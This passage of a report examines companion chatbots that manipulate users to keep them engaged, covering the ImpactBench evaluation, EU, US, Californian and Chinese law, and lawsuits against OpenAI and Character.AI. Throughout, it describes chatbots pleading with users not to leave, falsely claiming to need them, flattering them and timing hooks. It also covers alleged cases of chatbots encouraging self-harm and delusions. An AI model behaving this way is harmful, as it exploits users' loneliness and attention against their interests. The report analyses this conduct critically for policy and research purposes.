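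A monitoring system also has to read everything. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want future versions to run on the user's own device, because a company that collected these data could work out which users are easiest to influence.

### Testing replies and testing people

A developer can test a chatbot before release by having software talk to it and grade the replies. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) does this on a large scale, using 809 measures of good or bad behaviour drawn from expert opinion and 26 existing benchmarks. Simulated teenagers and adults held 48,540 six-turn conversations with ten models, and another model judged the transcripts. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. The scenarios deliberately put the models under pressure, so the second figure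 doesn't show how often they avoid harmful behaviour in everyday use.

In a sample of conversations, the judge agreed with most of the human experts 83.3% of the time. That supports the grading, but the experts were also reading transcripts, so they could assess whether a reply encouraged dependence but couldn't tell whether anyone became dependent. The same reassuring answer may help one person through a bad night and reinforce another's habit of asking for reassurance, and six turns are too few to reveal that habit.

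The two kinds of evidence can differ widely. In a trial with 6,474 people, up to 79% of participants followed a chatbot's advice about health, careers or relationships after one conversation, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues. Anderson and colleagues say that taking the advice didn't improve participants' wellbeing, even though a judge could have passed every one of those conversations.

ImpactBench is still useful because it is quick and can catch a pleading chatbot before release. Once the chatbot is in use, the company also needs trials that measure what happens to its users.

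### Two questions for designers

Most features will never go through a trial, so designers need a quicker test. They can ask whether users would endorse a technique if they knew about it, and whether the company would keep it if it didn't increase engagement.

A chatbot might remember that a user's mother is ill and ask how she is when the user opens the app. Most people would probably approve, even if they learned that the company had saved the information for this purpose. The company would also have a reason to keep the feature even if it didn't bring users back, because it spares them from explaining everything again.

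Now suppose the app sends the same question as a notification at 9 p.m., because people return most often at that hour. Few users would endorse the statement "We mention your mother when you are most likely to open the app." If the company found that the notifications brought nobody back, it would almost certainly stop sending them. The notification therefore fails both tests, even though the wording is the same. It would pass if the user had asked for a reminder to call their mother.

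Neither question is foolproof. Some people knowingly enjoy flattery, and companies judge their own motives generously. The second question becomes a stricter test if the team checks which features it has kept after they failed to raise engagement.

### Warmth, paternalism and competition

Restraint could hurt the people who benefit most from a companion, such as the lonely users who felt heard in De Freitas's earlier experiments. That is a good reason not to make chatbots cold, but it does little to justify pleading with users to stay, since a chatbot can listen patiently all evening and still let someone go to bed. Cases between warmth and pleading are harder to judge, such as a chatbot that says it missed the user. Removing that sentence may take away some real comfort, and the trials so far can't show how much.

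The charge of paternalism applies to only some measures. A company that stops pleading with Martin takes away nothing he asked for, but one that forces him to take breaks, or won't let the chatbot play the jealous character he designed, is overruling him. Anderson and colleagues try to avoid overruling users by letting them choose whether the chatbot should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them. The chatbot should explain any pushback in terms of the user's own goals, and the user can overrule it. The researchers admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. OpenAI's rule on real-world ties is harder to defend against the charge of paternalism, because an adult who is content with a chatbot for company can't opt out of it.

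The most serious objection is commercial. A careful company may lose its users to a careless one, which will manipulate them anyway. OpenAI's "Code Orange" over a safer but less popular model suggests that this pressure is real, but it doesn't apply equally to every technique. Pleading puts users off, so dropping it may even be good for business, whereas a company that gives up teasing and flattery while its competitors continue could lose users.

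## Legal protection against manipulative AI

If a law bound every company, careful ones would not have to worry about careless competitors, but no regulator can enforce a rule as vague as "don't manipulate people". Lawmakers have to define the offence by elements that can be proved with transcripts, company documents and witnesses. Each element they add also lets some manipulative designs escape liability.

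### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans an AI system if four elements are present together. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The four elements are applied below to a companion app that responds to a user's goodbye by saying it exists only for the user and needs them.

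| Element | What a regulator has to show | The pleading app |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Yes, since the claim of need is false |
| Distorted behaviour | The technique aims to change what people do to a material extent, or has that effect | Probably |
| Impaired decision | It appreciably weakens people's ability to decide in an informed way, and they decide differently as a result | For some users |
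| Significant harm | The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to | Rarely |

The ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques applies even without an intention to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, so it could cover the plea even if nobody wrote it. The plea's obviousness doesn't help the company either, because the act's introductory recitals also cover techniques that people notice but can't resist. Lawmakers therefore avoided the main weakness of defining manipulation as hidden influence.

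De Freitas and colleagues' experiment already provides evidence for the second element, since the plea kept people about 26 seconds longer than a neutral farewell did. A company's own retention tests would be better evidence. The third element is harder to prove. Most participants who replied to a manipulative farewell just repeated that they were leaving, and their judgement seems to have been intact. Martin is a better case, because he believes the app needs him and stays until a quarter past twelve.

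Most cases would fail on the fourth element, significant harm. Repeated every night for a year, the plea would take about 2.6 hours of a user's time and the more effective tease about 8.3. The recitals include harm that builds up over time, and the article covers harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that a million users had together lost 8.3 million hours. That argument seems weak, because the recitals describe significant harm as an important effect on people's health or finances, and losing a few hours over a year isn't obviously an important effect on either.

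The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, are non-binding, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. One of the Commission's examples is a general-purpose chatbot that may use manipulative techniques. Its provider should take precautions before release, such as safe design, technical safeguards and user controls. This makes the provider responsible for foreseeable behaviour, as far as preventing it is feasible and proportionate, and removing a plea takes little effort. But the example rests on the assumption that significant harm is likely, which a regulator would struggle to prove about the pleading app.

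Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. It lists age, disability and a person's social or economic situation, but not loneliness, and it also requires significant harm. So teasing, flattery and the nine o'clock notification about a user's sick mother will mostly fall outside the AI Act. The clearest candidates for a ban are rare and severe cases, such as an app that pleads with a suicidal user to stay in the app and keeps them from getting help. According to the guidelines, a practice the act allows can still break other laws, including consumer law.

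### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a new consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the law would apply only twelve months after entering into force. Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Regulators wouldn't have to prove significant harm, and in some cross-border cases the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

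An annex would also ban ten designs in all circumstances. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网, in *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), listed them from press reports of a leaked draft. They include repeatedly asking users to reverse a decision, presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and faking a notification that somebody has been in touch. The button labelled "still leave cruelly" seems to present refusal as the wrong choice. A companion that keeps begging users to stay after they say goodbye seems to be repeatedly asking them to reverse a decision. The ban would cover this only if a chatbot's message counts as part of an "interface", which companies will surely dispute.

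Consumer law normally protects decisions about buying things, and Martin buys nothing when he stays up. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would also treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. The law could then protect his extra 75 minutes. The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the proposal would save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time.

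The proposal is milder on addictive features. Companies would have to let adults switch off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or that could reasonably be foreseen to do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The leaked draft applied this requirement to AI that simulates a relationship to keep people interacting. The phrase "reasonably foreseen" suits chatbots because it covers behaviour that training produced without anyone choosing it. This proposal and another on children are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*).

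Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that an off switch leaves the work to users. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners and would prefer such features to be off until people choose them. The Commission considered and rejected this option, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% favoured opting in.

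The experiment with phone limits gives the off switch some support, because most people who received an optional limit kept using it. Switching off autoplay has an obvious effect, but it's much less clear what is left of a companion app once its simulated relationship is off. A company could meet the requirement with a switch that makes a devoted companion dull, and almost nobody would use it. A switch that stopped only the pleading and the hooks would be far more useful.

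### Stricter rules for children

The Commission's other proposal, the KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, deals with minors. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that Article 14 would require AI companions and general chatbots open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". This would cover small harms that add up over several messages, even if no single message looks harmful. For example, a companion may remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say it missed them and promise always to be there.

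It is hard to tell when attachment has become dependency, and a provider would have to predict this before release. The proposal would also stop chatbots from reusing a minor's earlier conversations by default. This removes one way of building attachment, but a chatbot without those conversations can miss an earlier warning sign, so the proposal makes an exception for safety. Roeingh also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly mention training, the source of much of this behaviour. This gap may matter less than it seems, because a provider would still have to control the resulting behaviour.

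### Two routes in the United States

American law has no general ban on manipulative AI. State attorneys general and injured users mostly rely on consumer protection law and product liability.

Consumer protection law forbids deceptive and unfair business practices. Deception is the simpler claim, because it requires a statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to them. A chatbot's statement "I exist solely for you" might qualify, and so might a promise to parents that a product is safe. Under the federal test, which many states follow in some form, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

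The Federal Trade Commission's 1980 policy statement on unfairness allows a small harm to many people to count as substantial, which makes American law more promising than the AI Act on this point. But under the same statement, emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, and a company will reply that anyone can avoid a pleading chatbot by closing the app. The warning-label experiment weakens that reply, since people who knew about the flattery were still influenced by it, though a judge might still think that adults can avoid the harm by putting down their phones.

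Product liability law lets people sue when a defective product injures them. In many states they must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The obvious alternative to the plea is a plain goodnight. But these claims usually require a physical injury or something close to it, so Martin can't sue over tired mornings. Parents can sue over the death of a child, which helps explain why the lawsuits so far are about the worst cases.

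A companion chatbot company also has weaker legal protection than a social network. Section 230, a federal statute, protects online services from most liability for what other people post, but a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product. Courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026).

### What the lawsuits allege

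Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Stan reports that the state, in an 83-page complaint, calls ChatGPT a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to model their own complaints on Florida's whether or not the state wins.

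Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers, and their complaints share long passages, but they filed separately, so nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the main allegation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states say, for example, that the products encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. They also make claims about children's data, bad tax advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes.

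These allegations are unproven. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

Manipulation is a secondary issue in these complaints, and the states could win on the safety claims without proving that OpenAI used flattery to build dependency. A court can compare a recorded statement to parents with what the company knew at the time, but the purpose behind a flattering reply would be much harder to prove. Even nine victories for the states might therefore do little to settle the law on manipulative design.

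Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026 and in October released passages that had been secret. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that these passages describe chatbots encouraging users in 2025 to starve or injure themselves. Some of the users were children, according to the complaint, which gives no ages. Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chats for minors and added crisis tools, and Oberoi couldn't reproduce the behaviour. The case is pending. The allegations are appalling if true, but a chatbot that insults a user and tells them to starve isn't keeping them engaged by exploiting a wish for company, so product liability suits the complaint better than a theory of manipulation.

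An earlier case was more relevant to the argument about attachment. In 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, sued Character.AI over his conversations with one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to continue and was willing to treat the app as a product for the claims about its design. Character.AI later settled, so no jury decided whether the design contributed to his death.

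In August 2026 Meta reached a large settlement with state attorneys general over alleged harm to teenage users of its social networks. Bernard and Hendrix see many of the same claims in the new suits against OpenAI, including manipulation to increase engagement. The settlement shows that states can turn complaints about engaging design into a case that one of the world's richest companies chooses to settle. But it doesn't establish that the allegations were true, since companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and the documents it might make public. It also offers little guidance on chatbots, because nobody in that case had to prove how a conversation affects a person.

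### California and China

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots directly. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a published procedure for responding to talk of suicide. They must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they aren't talking to a human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

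The law is useful against the most serious dangers but does little about manipulation. A chatbot can disclose that it is software and then plead with the user to stay. Martin's late chat lasts an hour and a quarter, which is too short to trigger a reminder even if he were fifteen. Before passing the bill, legislators dropped the provision that addressed engagement, which would have required operators to take steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use.

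China's internet regulator proposed much more direct rules for humanlike AI services in a draft published for comment in December 2025. Under the draft, a provider of emotional companionship may not obstruct users who want to leave, and must stop promptly when they ask, whether by button or in words. The provider may not make dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and must suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use.

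The rule about leaving is the best legal response in either country to chatbots that plead with users to stay. It applies to adults, and anyone can use a transcript to check whether a service broke it, without proving harm. The same draft also controls what humanlike services may say about politics and national security. A country could easily adopt the rule about leaving without these speech controls, but the combination shows why Americans in particular worry about giving governments power over what chatbots say.

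### Sunstein's right against manipulation

In 2025 Sunstein proposed a right not to be manipulated, and defined manipulation roughly as trickery that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberate choice. The definition is intentionally approximate because people use the word for a range of related practices, and a definition strict enough to decide every case would either miss obvious examples or include much ordinary advertising and courtship.

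That is tolerable in ethics but dangerous in a law with heavy fines. Sunstein would therefore have legislators start by prohibiting particular practices, the worst of which he compares to theft, rather than manipulation as such, just as the law doesn't forbid every lie. Lawmakers could use the general right to explain what is wrong with these practices and to recognise new ones.

The Digital Fairness Act combines a list of forbidden designs with a general prohibition. For chatbots, the list could include a rule that when a user says they are leaving, the chatbot may not ask them to stay or introduce an unrequested topic. A company would know whether it was complying, but it could also evade the rule by having the chatbot introduce an enticing topic two minutes before the user's usual bedtime, before they say they are leaving. That is the argument for keeping the general prohibition as well,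 despite its vagueness.

### Vagueness, speech and paternalism

The think tank ITIF (2026) makes the complaint about vagueness forcefully. It calls addictive design a "made-up category" with no clinical evidence behind it, and argues that a ban on encouraging "excessive" use might cover books and television. The lack of a diagnosis matters little here, because the complaint about overuse doesn't depend on one. But the point about books is a good one, since a regulator shouldn't fine anyone for a chatbot's cliffhanger without being able to explain how it differs from a thriller's. When the chatbot produces the cliffhanger just after the user says goodbye, the timing is enough to explain the difference, but that explanation doesn't cover a chatbot's story that is simply gripping.

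In the United States, the First Amendment may also limit legal protection against manipulative AI. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's restriction on selling violent video games to minors, holding that games are protected speech. Character.AI made a similar argument in the Setzer case. The judge declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, but other judges may disagree. Even if a language model has no rights of its own, its users have a right to receive information and stories, including stories that feature a jealous lover.

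How a legislature words a rule could decide whether it survives a court challenge. A law against chatbots expressing loneliness would restrict speech based on its content, and courts treat such laws with great suspicion. A law requiring a service to end a session when the user asks is much safer, because it applies regardless of what the chatbot was saying. Rules against misleading customers are also safer, since the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. It is less clear when a companion chatbot's "I missed you" is a sales pitch and when it is fiction the user has paid for.

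Paternalism is a weaker objection to most of these rules than it sounds. An off switch or a guaranteed exit gives adults an extra option that they don't have to use. The objection is strong only against rules that override adults' choices, such as compulsory breaks. Paternalism is easier to justify for children, but a ban on remembering earlier conversations might make a chatbot less useful to a sixteen-year-old who confides in it for good reasons.

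### Proving that a design caused the harm

Suppose a company adds pleading to its app, and the share of users who suffer some serious harm in a year rises from 20 to 30 in every 100,000. Among a million users, 300 suffer the harm, and 200 of them would have suffered it anyway, so the company has seriously harmed 100 people. But the chance that the pleading caused the harm in any one case is only a third. In a civil trial, a plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not the cause, so if all 300 sued, they would all lose on these figures alone.

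Evidence about the individual can help. A transcript in which someone says goodbye four times, and the AI talks them out of leaving each time, is stronger evidence than any average. But people who come to serious harm have often been ill or isolated for years, and the company's lawyers will point this out. Nobody has yet run the long trial needed to estimate even the two rates in the example.

A regulator has an easier task than a plaintiff because it can rely on the 100 extra injuries without identifying who suffered them. A rule against a named practice is easier still to enforce because it requires no proof of injury. The DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) instead suggests making traders prove that their designs don't exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. Companies hold most of the evidence, including their own test results, but even an honest company may be unable to prove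 that its chatbot exploits nobody, and a small one couldn't afford to try. A narrower and fairer duty would require companies that test a feature for retention to also measure regret and lost sleep, and give regulators the results.
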